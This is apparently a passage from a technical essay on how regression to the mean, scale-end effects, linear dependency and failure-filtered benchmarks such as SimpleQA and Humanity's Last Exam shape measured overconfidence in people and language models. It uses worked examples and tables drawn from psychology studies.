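In the example, r is 0.6 and the standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.15, so b = 0.6 × (0.09 / 0.15) = 0.36. The ratio of the standard deviations equals r because the judge is calibrated. For any calibrated judge, the covariance between confidence and success probability equals the variance of confidence, so b = r². A calibrated judge therefore always shows some compression unless its confidence tracks success probability perfectly. Better information makes the line steeper. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, r would be 0.8 and b would be 0.64, and the bias on each half would shrink from 9.6 to 5.4 points.

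Regression to the mean can produce this pattern without any psychological bias. Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 cases, each with a true score and a self-estimate, in *The End of Overconfidence*, their review of a book by the psychologist Don Moore. Both variables had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation was 0.55. Because the standard deviations are equal, the slope for predicting self-estimates from true scores is also 0.55. Cases with a true score of 80 therefore have an average self-estimate of 66.5, and cases with a true score of 20 have one of 33.5. On average, low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves.

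Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, used a single task to produce both underconfidence and overconfidence in people. Their 183 participants guessed the weights of people in ten photographs, then estimated how many of their guesses were correct. One group's guesses counted as correct if they were within 40 pounds of the real weight, and the other's only if they were within 3 pounds. On average, the 40-pound group underestimated its score by 1.93 out of 10, and the 3-pound group overestimated its score by 1.35. In a pretest, about 85% of guesses fell within 40 pounds and about 15% within 3 pounds. If the scores in the experiment were similar, average scores were about 1.5 in the 3-pound group and 8.5 in the 40-pound group, while average estimates were about 2.8 and 6.6. The slope of estimates against scores would then be roughly 0.53.

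Prims and Moore write that this logic holds whenever the correlation between actual and estimated performance is below 1. That is slightly too strong, because the slope also depends on how widely the estimates vary. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 can reach a slope of 1 by making its estimates more extreme, but it then becomes less well calibrated.

### The same answers sorted two ways

For decades, psychologists had two bodies of evidence that seemed to contradict each other. In experiments on how people revise their opinions as evidence comes in, researchers calculated the objective probability and averaged people's estimates at each level of it. The estimates were too cautious, which looks like underconfidence. In calibration experiments, researchers instead measured the share of correct answers at each level of stated confidence, and generally found overconfidence.

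Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data could indicate overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both effects with a model in which random error alters people's true judgements before they state them as probabilities.

Suppose the judge in the example now reports 0.9 when it classifies a question as easy and 0.6 when it classifies one as hard, and it still gets the type wrong 20% of the time. It then reports 0.9 for 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and 0.6 for 100 easy questions and 400 hard ones, the same counts as before.

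| How the researcher sorts the answers | Group | Mean confidence | Share correct | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By true success probability | Easy questions | 0.84 | 0.90 | −0.06 |
| | Hard questions | 0.66 | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| By stated confidence | Reports of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| | Reports of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.06 |

When the researcher sorts questions by the judge's probability of success, confidence differs by 18 points between the groups and accuracy by 30, so the judge looks too timid. When the researcher sorts them by stated confidence, confidence differs by 30 points and accuracy by 18, so the judge looks too bold. In the top group, the judge appears 6 points underconfident when questions are sorted by success probability and 6 points overconfident when they are sorted by stated confidence.

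The labels "underconfidence" and "overconfidence" fit more neatly on a full-range scale. Suppose half of a set of statements each have a 90% chance of being true and the other half a 10% chance, and a judge reports those figures but mixes up the two types 20% of the time. The judge's reports average 74% for the statements with a 90% chance and 26% for those with a 10% chance, so they seem too close to 50%. But when the statements are grouped by the judge's rating, only 74% of those rated at 90% are true, and 26% of those rated at 10% are, so the ratings are too extreme.

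Studies of language models group answers by stated confidence when they plot a calibration curve, and roughly by success probability when they compare easy and hard question sets. Some papers do both. If a model's confidence is noisy, it can be overconfident on its most confident answers and underconfident on its easiest questions, and both findings correctly describe the same set of answers.

In 2000, the journal that had published Erev and colleagues' argument ran a critique titled *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* Random mistakes can't explain all overconfidence, at least in the example. Over the full 1,000 questions, the judge's mean confidence is 0.75, the same as its share correct. The mistakes tilt the line without raising it, so average overconfidence over a balanced mixture must have another cause, unless the ends of the response scale push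 the judge's errors in one direction.

### Noise, limited information or insensitivity

Researchers have explained compression in several ways, and the explanations differ on whether the judge is doing anything wrong.

Random error is the simplest of them. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, work out a case in which it produces exactly the line above. They assume that people estimate an event's probability by counting how many remembered episodes contain it, and that they misread each episode with a small probability d. An episode that contains the event counts correctly with probability 1 − d, and one that doesn't contain it counts by mistake with probability d. The average estimate is therefore

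p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = d + (1 − 2d)p.

So a = d, b = 1 − 2d, and the crossover is 0.5 no matter how large d is. If d is 0.1, an event with a probability of 0.9 gets an average estimate of 0.82, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.18.

To test this, Costello and Watts combined estimates in a way that should cancel the noise. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero for any two events. The same d appears in all four average estimates and is added twice and subtracted twice, so the combination should still average zero even though the separate estimates are biased. In two experiments, people's averages were close to zero. This is good evidence that noise biases estimates of event probabilities. But this kind of noise can't account for much of the overconfidence in language models. Because its crossover is at 0.5, it would make a model underconfident on any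 set where the model is usually right, and the models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on BoolQ, where most of their answers were right.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, instead treat compression as a sensible response to limited information. A person who has just finished a quiz had some expectation of the score beforehand, with a mean of m, and now has a gut feeling about it, y, which is accurate on average but noisy. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

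estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y.

If the distributions are normal, w is the variance of the error in the gut feeling, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the scores the person expected. When the gut feeling is perfect, w is zero and the estimate equals the true score. As the gut feeling becomes worthless, w approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the average score the person expected.

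Because the gut feeling is right on average, the mean estimate for a true score x is wm + (1 − w)x. This is the same line as before, with b = 1 − w and the crossover at m. In Moore and Healy's account, people overestimate their scores on quizzes that turn out harder than they expected and underestimate them on quizzes that turn out easier. People who get 60% right on a quiz would, on average, overestimate their score if they had expected 80% and underestimate it if they had expected 40%.

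Moore and Healy had 82 people each take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions, and paid them more for accurate estimates of their scores.

| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Estimates rose by 7.14 points from the hard quizzes to the easy ones, while scores rose by 8.15, a slope of about 0.88. The slope was much lower in the weight-guessing experiment, perhaps because people can usually tell whether they knew a trivia answer but have little way of telling whether a guessed weight is within 3 pounds. Participants saw their real scores after every quiz, but their average overestimation did not detectably change over the experiment. Moore and Healy had expected feedback to have little effect, since people who already make the best use of their information have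 little room to improve.

The experiment can't show whether people gave their gut feeling the right weight because, as Moore and Healy acknowledge, researchers don't observe the feeling itself. Moore and Healy's predictions require only that estimates fall between the expectation and the evidence, which would happen even if people gave the evidence far too little weight.

Grieco and Hogarth (2008), in *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, tested the theory with quizzes of 20 questions. Participants who chose between two answers underestimated their scores by 1.85 on average, while those who chose among five overestimated theirs by 2.40. These results fit the theory, but its prediction about rank failed. Moore and Healy had argued that people know even less about other people's scores than about their own, and so should rank themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high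 on easy ones. When Grieco and Hogarth's participants could bet on their rank, their choices showed neither error. Once they learned their actual scores, though, they changed their bets in the direction that rational updating predicts.

Alternatively, the judge may be insensitive, meaning that it has information about difficulty but adjusts its confidence too little in response. Some evidence from people suggests this. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) studied people doing a task with three levels of increasing difficulty. They were underconfident about the first level, which 87% of them passed, and overconfident about the other two. After they passed the first level, their confidence did not rise in proportion to their chances of further success.

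Michael and colleagues use more than one of these explanations for language models. They call regression to the mean the most parsimonious explanation of the hard-easy effect and describe confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, but they also conclude that the models did not lower their confidence enough on hard questions. Insensitivity seems a better description of at least one model, Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence on LifeEval hardly changed with the radius even though the prompt stated it.

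Since all of these explanations predict a line with a slope below 1, the hard-easy effect alone can't show which is right. The calibration curve on a mixed test provides more evidence. The four judges below have the same cue and answer the same 1,000 questions, so each is right 84% of the time when it gives its higher report and 66% when it gives its lower one.

| Judge | Reports | Slope b | Bias, hard half | Bias, easy half | Brier score |
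|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | 0.78 or 0.72 | 0.12 | +0.132 | −0.132 | 0.183 |
| Calibrated | 0.84 or 0.66 | 0.36 | +0.096 | −0.096 | 0.179 |
| Trusts the cue completely | 0.90 or 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.060 | −0.060 | 0.183 |
| Exaggerates | 1.00 or 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.205 |

The insensitive judge is underconfident at its higher report and overconfident at its lower one, so its calibration curve is steeper than the diagonal. The judge that trusts the cue completely makes the opposite errors, so its curve is too flat. Random error also flattens the curve. The calibrated judge is on the diagonal, as the theory of limited information predicts for a mixture like the one the judge expected. The exaggerating judge has no bias on either half, but only because it claims to be certain of answers that are right 84% of the time. A researcher who picked the judge with the smallest hard-easy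 effect would therefore pick the one with the worst Brier score of the four.

Changing what the judge knows is another way to tell the explanations apart. If limited information is the cause, telling the judge that a set is unusually hard should lower its confidence and remove much of the bias, whereas if the judge is insensitive, its confidence would hardly change.

Repeating the questions can help identify random error. If the judge that reports 0.9 or 0.6 errs independently each time, two reports on the same question will differ 32% of the time, whereas a misleading cue in the question would produce the same wrong report again. This is easier to test on language models than on people, because a model can answer the same question many times with no record of its earlier answers. But averaging the repeated reports would not remove the compression. The averages would settle near 0.84 on easy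 questions and 0.66 on hard ones, because this judge's errors can only be too low on an easy question and too high on a hard one.

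## Does the hard-easy pattern say anything about the judge?

In the 1990s, many psychologists treated the hard-easy effect as one of the most reliable findings about human confidence, and some built theories of judgement on it. On general-knowledge questions with two options, people tended to be overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more. Juslin and colleagues argued that much of this pattern would appear even if people knew their chances of being right exactly. Some of it comes from regression to the mean, and some from scale-end effects and linear dependency, which result from how researchers collect and plot the answers.

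### Errors at the ends of the scale

Suppose a judge knows its exact chance of being right on every two-option question but reports it inaccurately. Half of its reports are 10 points too high and half are 10 points too low. The scale runs only from 50% to 100%, so the judge reports 50% or 100% when an error would take it below or above that range.

| True chance of being right | Reports | Mean report | Bias score |
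|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 or 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 or 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 or 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The errors cancel in the middle of the scale, but at the ends they can go only one way, so the judge looks overconfident when it is guessing and underconfident when it can't be wrong. The bias falls by 0.10 while accuracy rises by 0.50, a slope of −0.2. (If b is the slope of confidence against accuracy, the slope of bias against accuracy is b − 1.) Larger errors make the slope steeper. A judge whose reports scatter evenly over the scale, whatever the question, averages 0.75 on every test, so its slope is −1. Both judges switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at 75%, the middle of the scale, which is about where people switched.

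Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of people's random errors from almost 40,000 answers collected in their own laboratory. They assumed that people's underlying beliefs were perfectly calibrated, added random error to them, and adjusted its size until the simulated answers matched the real ones. The best fit had a standard deviation of about 14 points (a variance of 0.02). With errors of that size, the ends of the scale alone produced a slope of −0.22, from about 6 points of overconfidence on a test where people get half the answers right to about 6 points of underconfidence on one where they get them all right.

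### Accuracy on both axes

Linear dependency is an arithmetic problem with the usual way of looking for a hard-easy effect, which is to plot the bias score against the share of correct answers. The bias score is mean confidence minus the share correct, so the share correct affects both axes. If luck raises the share correct by 5 percentage points, with mean confidence unchanged, the dot on the graph moves 5 points to the right and 5 points down.

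Juslin and colleagues give an example with four groups of answers, which could come from four people or four topics. In every group, true accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.75. By chance, two groups score 0.80 and the other two score 0.70. The high-scoring groups appear underconfident by 0.05 and the low-scoring ones overconfident by 0.05. Plotting overconfidence against observed accuracy gives a slope of −1 and a perfect negative correlation, although no group is miscalibrated.

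Mean confidence also varies by chance, but less than accuracy does, because each answer is either right or wrong and a few unlucky questions can shift accuracy. Plotting bias against mean confidence should therefore weaken the artefact. When Juslin and colleagues did this for 130 sets of human data, they found no slope reliably different from zero.

### How much survives correction

*Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) introduced a simple way to remove linear dependency. The researcher splits each set of questions in two, then measures accuracy on one half and bias on the other. A lucky run in the first half makes the set look easy but doesn't affect the bias measured in the second half.

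Juslin and colleagues applied this method to 17 of their own data sets, whose questions they had drawn at random from a defined subject. They also subtracted the slope that the ends of the scale should produce.

| Correction | Slope of bias against accuracy (95% interval) | Variance in bias that accuracy explains |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
| Scale ends | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
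| Both | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

After both corrections, the line predicts 3 points of overconfidence when people get half the answers right and 6 points of underconfidence when they get them all right. Juslin and colleagues call this a near elimination of the hard-easy effect. But the interval is wide, from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one about three quarters the size of the original estimate.

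Both corrections could also remove too much. The scale-end correction counts every departure from calibration as random error, but later work by Merkle and others suggests that the estimated error probably includes some systematic bias. Splitting the questions makes each half a noisier measure of difficulty than the whole set, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a slope. Suppose the true slope is −0.40, the sets differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each half has 20 questions that the judge gets right about 80% of the time. The split-half method would give a slope of about −0.22 on average. Juslin and colleagues warn that mistakes may accumulate when researchers stack one correction on another. Still, their results make it hard to treat the uncorrected slope of −0.63 as a measurement of anything psychological.

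### Why almost every judge shows the effect

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), worked out exactly when the effect occurs. Merkle defines it as a negative covariance, across tests, between accuracy and bias. Since bias is confidence minus accuracy,

cov(accuracy, bias) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy).

Write r for the correlation between accuracy and mean confidence across tests, and s_a and s_c for their standard deviations. The covariance of accuracy and confidence is r × s_a × s_c, so

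cov(accuracy, bias) = s_a × (r × s_c − s_a).

The effect therefore appears if and only if r × s_c is smaller than s_a. Because r can't exceed 1, this holds whenever mean confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. Dividing both sides by s_a gives r × s_c / s_a < 1, which is the requirement that b be below 1, with the observed share correct in place of the true success probability.

Bad judges meet this condition easily. Merkle gives the example of a student who rushes through a 45-minute confidence experiment in three minutes. If the student's confidence is unrelated to the questions, r is zero and the covariance is −var(accuracy), which is negative on any set of tests where scores vary.

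A perfect judge meets it too, which is harder to see. Take the earlier pool of questions, half with a success probability of 0.9 and half with 0.6, but give the judge a cue that is never wrong, so that it always reports a question's exact success probability. When a researcher plots its confidence against success probability, b is 1 and there is no hard-easy effect.

Now give this judge many short tests of n questions, drawn at random from the pool. With p for the success probability of a question and E for an average over the pool,

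var(accuracy) = [E(p(1 − p)) + var(p)] / n,

cov(accuracy, confidence) = var(p) / n.

The term E(p(1 − p)) is the luck involved in getting each answer right or wrong. It affects accuracy but not confidence. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

cov(accuracy, bias) = −E(p(1 − p)) / n,

which is below zero unless the judge is certain to be right or certain to be wrong on every question. In the example, E(p(1 − p)) is 0.165 and var(p) is 0.0225, so the slope of bias against accuracy is −0.165/0.1875 = −0.88. On a test where the judge happens to get 85% right instead of its usual 75%, it will appear underconfident by 8.8 points on average. All that changed was its luck.

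In the extreme case of a test with a single question, the judge's accuracy is either 0 or 1. The judge looks overconfident if it is wrong, and underconfident if it is right but was less than certain. A researcher who labels questions "hard" because this judge got them wrong will always find a hard-easy effect.

Merkle also allowed for random error in the reports. In that model, mean confidence varies less than accuracy as long as the variance of the error is below E(p(1 − p)). If the success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, this limit is 0.167, while estimates of the error variance for people range from 0.015 to 0.03. In simulations that kept reports within the bounds of the scale, only 146 of 353,495 combinations of judge and test showed no hard-easy effect. In all 146, the judge was nearly certain about almost every question on the test.

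Researchers can't tell how good a judge is from the mere presence of the hard-easy effect, but they can learn something from the size of the slope. Merkle concludes that the effect is uninformative, but Merkle's tests all come from the same pool, so they differ only by chance. When researchers deliberately compare easy and hard sets with many questions in each, chance contributes little. The perfect judge's slope is then close to zero, while the careless student's stays at −1.

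Comparing only two tests also can't establish a trend in either direction. Merkle discusses experiments in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests, and notes that such reversals can occur within a larger set of results that shows a clear hard-easy effect. Many comparisons of language models use only two benchmarks, an easy one and a hard one.

### The case for a real bias

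Other psychologists thought the pattern came from a fault in how people weigh evidence. Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), distinguish the strength of evidence from its weight. A glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer hardly knows the candidate. They argue that people respond mostly to strength, so they should be overconfident when evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is modest but has a lot of weight. In *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), a report on this research, Tversky adds that the theory can explain why overconfidence depends on the difficulty of the questions.

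Tversky's 1990 report of the same name includes an early draft of the article, which describes an unusually clean test. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose estimates came closest to the correct values would win $20. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, so five heads and no tails gives the same odds as 19 heads and 14 tails.

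| Result | Correct probability | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

The students were too sure after a short run of heads and far too cautious after a long, mixed series. In a regression, the proportion of heads influenced their estimates almost six times as much as the number of spins, although the two should have had equal influence.

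Neither artefact can explain this difference. Tversky and Griffin compared the estimates with calculated probabilities, so luck did not affect the scoring, and the ends of the scale should affect two cases with the same correct answer in the same way. The students also had all the information they needed. This is good evidence of a real fault in judgement, though from only 16 people and an artificial task. It does less to explain the hard-easy effect, because among the five-spin results, the students were most overconfident about the one with the highest correct probability, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

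The evidence is more disputed for general knowledge. Griffin and Tversky asked people which of two randomly drawn US states ranked higher on some attribute. Mean confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68% for questions about population. People were also overconfident about voting rates and education, and their answers on those topics were no better than guesses. Juslin and colleagues object that all three topics were hard enough for the artefacts to produce overconfidence. They say a researcher could use the same logic to prove that people are naturally underconfident, by asking only very easy questions.

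The objection is sound in principle, but the artefact seems too small to explain the overconfidence. At 68% correct, the line that Juslin and colleagues calculated for scale ends predicts about 2 points of overconfidence, and the gap on population was 7. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) reports a larger gap. In that study, 39 people read short personality profiles of other students, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted how those students had answered 78 questions about their habits and the jobs that would suit them. Mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. Scale ends would account for about 4 of those 12.5 points if people's errors were as large as in the general-knowledge tests.

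Brenner and colleagues also answer the claim by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu that the same data can show both overconfidence and underconfidence. They consider the overall bias score the right test of overconfidence, and it stays the same no matter how researchers sort the answers. Lyle Brenner also wrote *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?*, the 2000 critique of Erev and colleagues.

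The two camps disagree less about the hard-easy effect than their titles suggest. Brenner and colleagues call the effect "hardly surprising", because we should expect confidence minus accuracy to fall as accuracy rises. They defend the average level of overconfidence instead.

### From short quizzes to large benchmarks

Human experiments often use a few dozen questions, while benchmarks for language models can have thousands, so the artefacts don't carry over in the same proportions. If a model has a success probability p on each of n questions, the share it gets right will typically differ from p by

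√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 80% accuracy, the sampling error is 6.3 points on 40 questions and 1.3 points on 1,000. The table shows the slope that sampling error alone would create for a model whose mean confidence equals its true accuracy on every question set. The slope is −v/(v + s²), where v is the square of the sampling error and s is the standard deviation of true accuracy across the sets.

| Questions per set | Sampling error | Slope if true accuracy varies by 10 points | Slope if true accuracy varies by 2 points |
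|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 points | −0.29 | −0.91 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | −0.14 | −0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | −0.002 | −0.04 |

Linear dependency nearly disappears on large benchmarks that clearly differ in difficulty, but it can return when researchers divide a benchmark into small topics or compare sets of almost equal difficulty. It is as strong with 1,000 questions per set and a 2-point spread in difficulty as with 40 questions per set and a 10-point spread.

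Luck can't explain much of the pattern that Michael and colleagues found across their question sets. LSAT-AR, the logic puzzles, had only 86 questions, so a single model's score could easily be off by 5 points, but the average bias rose by 30 points, from −0.05 on the science questions of SciQ to +0.25 on the puzzles. Linear dependency plays no part on LifeEval, because luck doesn't affect the score, so the hard-easy effect there must have other causes.

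Adding questions does not move the ends of the confidence scale. On SciQ, the models got 96% right. If their reports contained as much random error as people's, and every question had the same success probability, the upper end of the scale would make them look underconfident by about 4 points. They were underconfident by 5, so their underconfidence on SciQ may be little more than the effect of random error near the top of the scale. The same calculation gives only 3 points for the reading questions of SAT-EN, where the models were underconfident by 12.

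The ends of the confidence scale explain much less on hard questions. GPT-4o got 36% of the logic puzzles right, with a mean confidence of 86%. With five options, confidence in the favourite can range from 20% to 100%. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they can raise the model's average report on a puzzle it is bound to get wrong to at most 60%, the middle of that range. Even if GPT-4o had been certain of the 36% it solved and bound to fail on the rest, such errors could have raised its mean confidence only to about 74%.

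Compression doesn't fade with more questions. It was severe here, since the eleven models were about as confident on the logic puzzles as on the reading questions but got far fewer of the puzzles right. Their mean confidence was far from either end of the scale on both sets, and the difference in accuracy is much too large to be luck. The cause could still be limited information rather than insensitivity.

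Stronger evidence comes from a test that Juslin and colleagues proposed for people. On two-option questions, both artefacts favour overconfidence below 75% accuracy and underconfidence above it, so overconfidence on an easy set is much harder to attribute to them. They found no general-knowledge study with randomly drawn questions in which people answered more than 75% correctly and were significantly overconfident. The language models' results on BoolQ, a set of 2,503 true-or-false questions, come close to such a case. The eleven models averaged 82% correct and 92% confidence. The sampling error is under one point, and the effect of the scale ends should have made the models look slightly underconfident. The 10 points of overconfidence are therefore attributable to the models, unless BoolQ has a disproportionate number of misleading questions.

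## How does the choice of questions push the result one way?

A well-calibrated judge looks overconfident on a test with too many misleading questions and underconfident on one with too few. Psychologists discovered this with ordinary quiz questions. Builders of AI benchmarks have since made the problem worse, because they can run a model on each candidate question and keep only the ones it gets wrong.

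### Random questions and trick questions

A German who doesn't know the populations of two West German cities can guess which is larger by asking whether only one of them has a team in the top soccer league. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, calculated that the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who has learned this from experience and reports 91% confidence is well calibrated over all the pairs where the cue applies. But if a quiz writer takes 100 of those pairs and keeps only the nine exceptions and nine of the others, the cue is right half the time, and the same person, reasoning in the same way, is overconfident by 41 percentage points.

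Quiz writers like to ask about exceptions. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong. Hardly any quiz would ask the same question about Berlin and Rome.

In a test of the idea, 80 students answered two sets of questions. The first set contained 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The second covered all 300 pairs of 25 cities, drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

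| Questions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | +0.138 |
| City pairs, drawn at random | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.009 |

A repeat with 97 new students gave bias scores of +0.154 on the general-knowledge questions and +0.028 on the random city pairs. In the first experiment, the researchers also picked out 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the students were overconfident on those too, so the subject matter wasn't the cause. But picking the hard pairs changes both selection and difficulty, so the result can't show which one matters. Griffin and Tversky objected that the random set was simply easier.

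Gigerenzer and colleagues found some evidence against this objection in a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates. Participants were more accurate on general-knowledge questions than at predicting basketball games, yet they were more overconfident about general knowledge, which is the reverse of the hard-easy effect. Nobody could have picked the games for being misleading, because the results weren't known yet.

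Juslin and colleagues later tested the objection more directly, using 130 sets of results on two-option general-knowledge questions. They counted a set's questions as randomly selected only if the study defined a population of things to ask about and drew from it by chance.

| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of results | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
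| Bias score | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Average size of the bias, ignoring its sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Bias score on hard sets, matched at 65% correct | +0.10 | +0.05 |

Selection lowered accuracy by 8 points but did not change confidence, as one would expect if people trust their usual cues and the quiz writer has picked questions on which those cues fail. Among sets of equal difficulty, selected sets still showed about 5 points more overconfidence than random ones. That comparison uses only 12 random sets, and the studies differed in other ways. But Juslin and colleagues counted a set as selected whenever a study didn't explain how it chose its questions, so some random sets may be misclassified, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

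People seem to know that quizzes are tricky, but they don't use this knowledge when judging individual questions. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked students how many of the last 50 questions they had answered correctly, the students' estimates were too low by about one for the general-knowledge quiz and about nine for the random city pairs. The students apparently expected the usual proportion of trick questions.

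### What a filter does to a calibrated model

Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. Its chance of answering correctly is 90% on half of them and 50% on the other half, so it gets 70% right on average and its bias score is zero. A benchmark builder runs the model once, and it answers 450 of the easier questions and 250 of the harder ones correctly. It gets the other 50 easier questions and 250 harder ones wrong.

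The builder keeps the 300 questions the model got wrong and asks them again. The model now gets (50 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.5)/300 = 56.7% right. Its stated confidence is still 70%, so it looks overconfident by 13 points. On the 700 questions it got right the first time, the same model gets 75.7% right on a second try, so it looks underconfident by almost 6 points.

For a model that states the same confidence throughout, the size of the shift depends on how much the questions vary. With m for the average success probability in the pool and v for its variance,

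accuracy on a retest of failed questions = m − v/(1 − m),

accuracy on a retest of passed questions = m + v/m.

Here m is 0.7 and v is 0.04. If every question had the same success probability, v would be zero and the filter would not change the measured accuracy. At the other extreme, a model that gives the same answer every time has a success probability of either 0 or 1 on each question. It would fail all the kept questions again, and its 70% confidence would look like 70 points of overconfidence.

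The shift also depends on how well the model's confidence tracks the difficulty of the questions. If the model in the example had 90% confidence on the easier questions and 50% on the harder ones, its mean confidence on the 300 failures would be 56.7%, the same as its accuracy on the retest. When the model answers the questions again, the filter makes it look overconfident only to the extent that its confidence doesn't reflect differences in difficulty.

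Some benchmark builders use filters that are stricter or looser than requiring a single failure. The table shows the effect of several filters on the same 1,000 questions, assuming that repeated answers are independent and that the model's stated confidence is always 70%.

| The builder keeps a question if | Questions kept | Accuracy on a retest | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four answers are wrong | 31 | 50.1% | +0.20 |
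| The first answer is wrong | 300 | 56.7% | +0.13 |
| At least one of four answers is wrong | 641 | 60.7% | +0.09 |
| At least one of twenty answers is wrong | 939 | 68.7% | +0.01 |
| The first answer is right | 700 | 75.7% | −0.06 |

### Benchmarks built from failures

Several well-known benchmarks contain only questions that models had failed. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) filtered its 2,500 expert questions much more strictly. It kept a question only if several leading models couldn't solve it or, if it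 was multiple-choice, did worse on average than random guessing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a loose filter on questions that are easy for people, keeping a question only if at least one of five models made at least one mistake in four tries.

| Benchmark | Filter | Accuracy of the models first tested |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Strict | 2.7% to 13.4% |
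| SimpleQA | Moderate | 5.1% to 42.7% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Loose | 68.7% to 97.8% |

The order matches the strictness of the filters, but the questions differ so much in other ways that the filters can't be the only cause.

On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence. They also measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. By that measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated on the same questions, so the filter doesn't make every measure of confidence too high. If the filter lowered o1-preview's accuracy, the same measure might show underconfidence on a random set of trivia.

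In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave GPT-4o the same SimpleQA questions in two formats. GPT-4o got 35% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.450 when it had to produce the answer itself, and 73% right with an ECE of 0.037 when it could choose among four options. ECE fell by 41 points while accuracy rose by 38, so the model's confidence probably changed little. The questions had all been chosen because GPT-4 models had trouble with them, but GPT-4o was still close to calibrated once the format made them easier.

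Phan and colleagues report more extreme figures for Humanity's Last Exam. They use RMS calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it is never smaller than the ECE. It ranged from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o, which answered 2.7% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, GPT-4o's confidence could be at most 2.7 points too low on average, so the test could hardly have found underconfidence.

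Because of the filter, a model could have a very high calibration error on the final benchmark but only a modest one on the pool of questions it came from. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. Suppose each attempt was a different question, and a model stated 90% confidence every time and solved every question the filter removed. It would have got at least 81% of the whole pool right, so it would have been overconfident by at most 9 percentage points. On the remaining questions, it could still have been overconfident by nearly 90 points. No actual model can have done that well on the removed questions, because a question could be removed when only some of the models solved it, and contributors also reworked some of their questions.

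Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers to noise, because models answer inconsistently from one run to the next, as happens on the retest in the example above.

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing it. If 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps all of the faulty questions and only a fifth of the rest. About 21% of the resulting benchmark is then faulty, and on those questions a model that is confident and right counts as overconfident.

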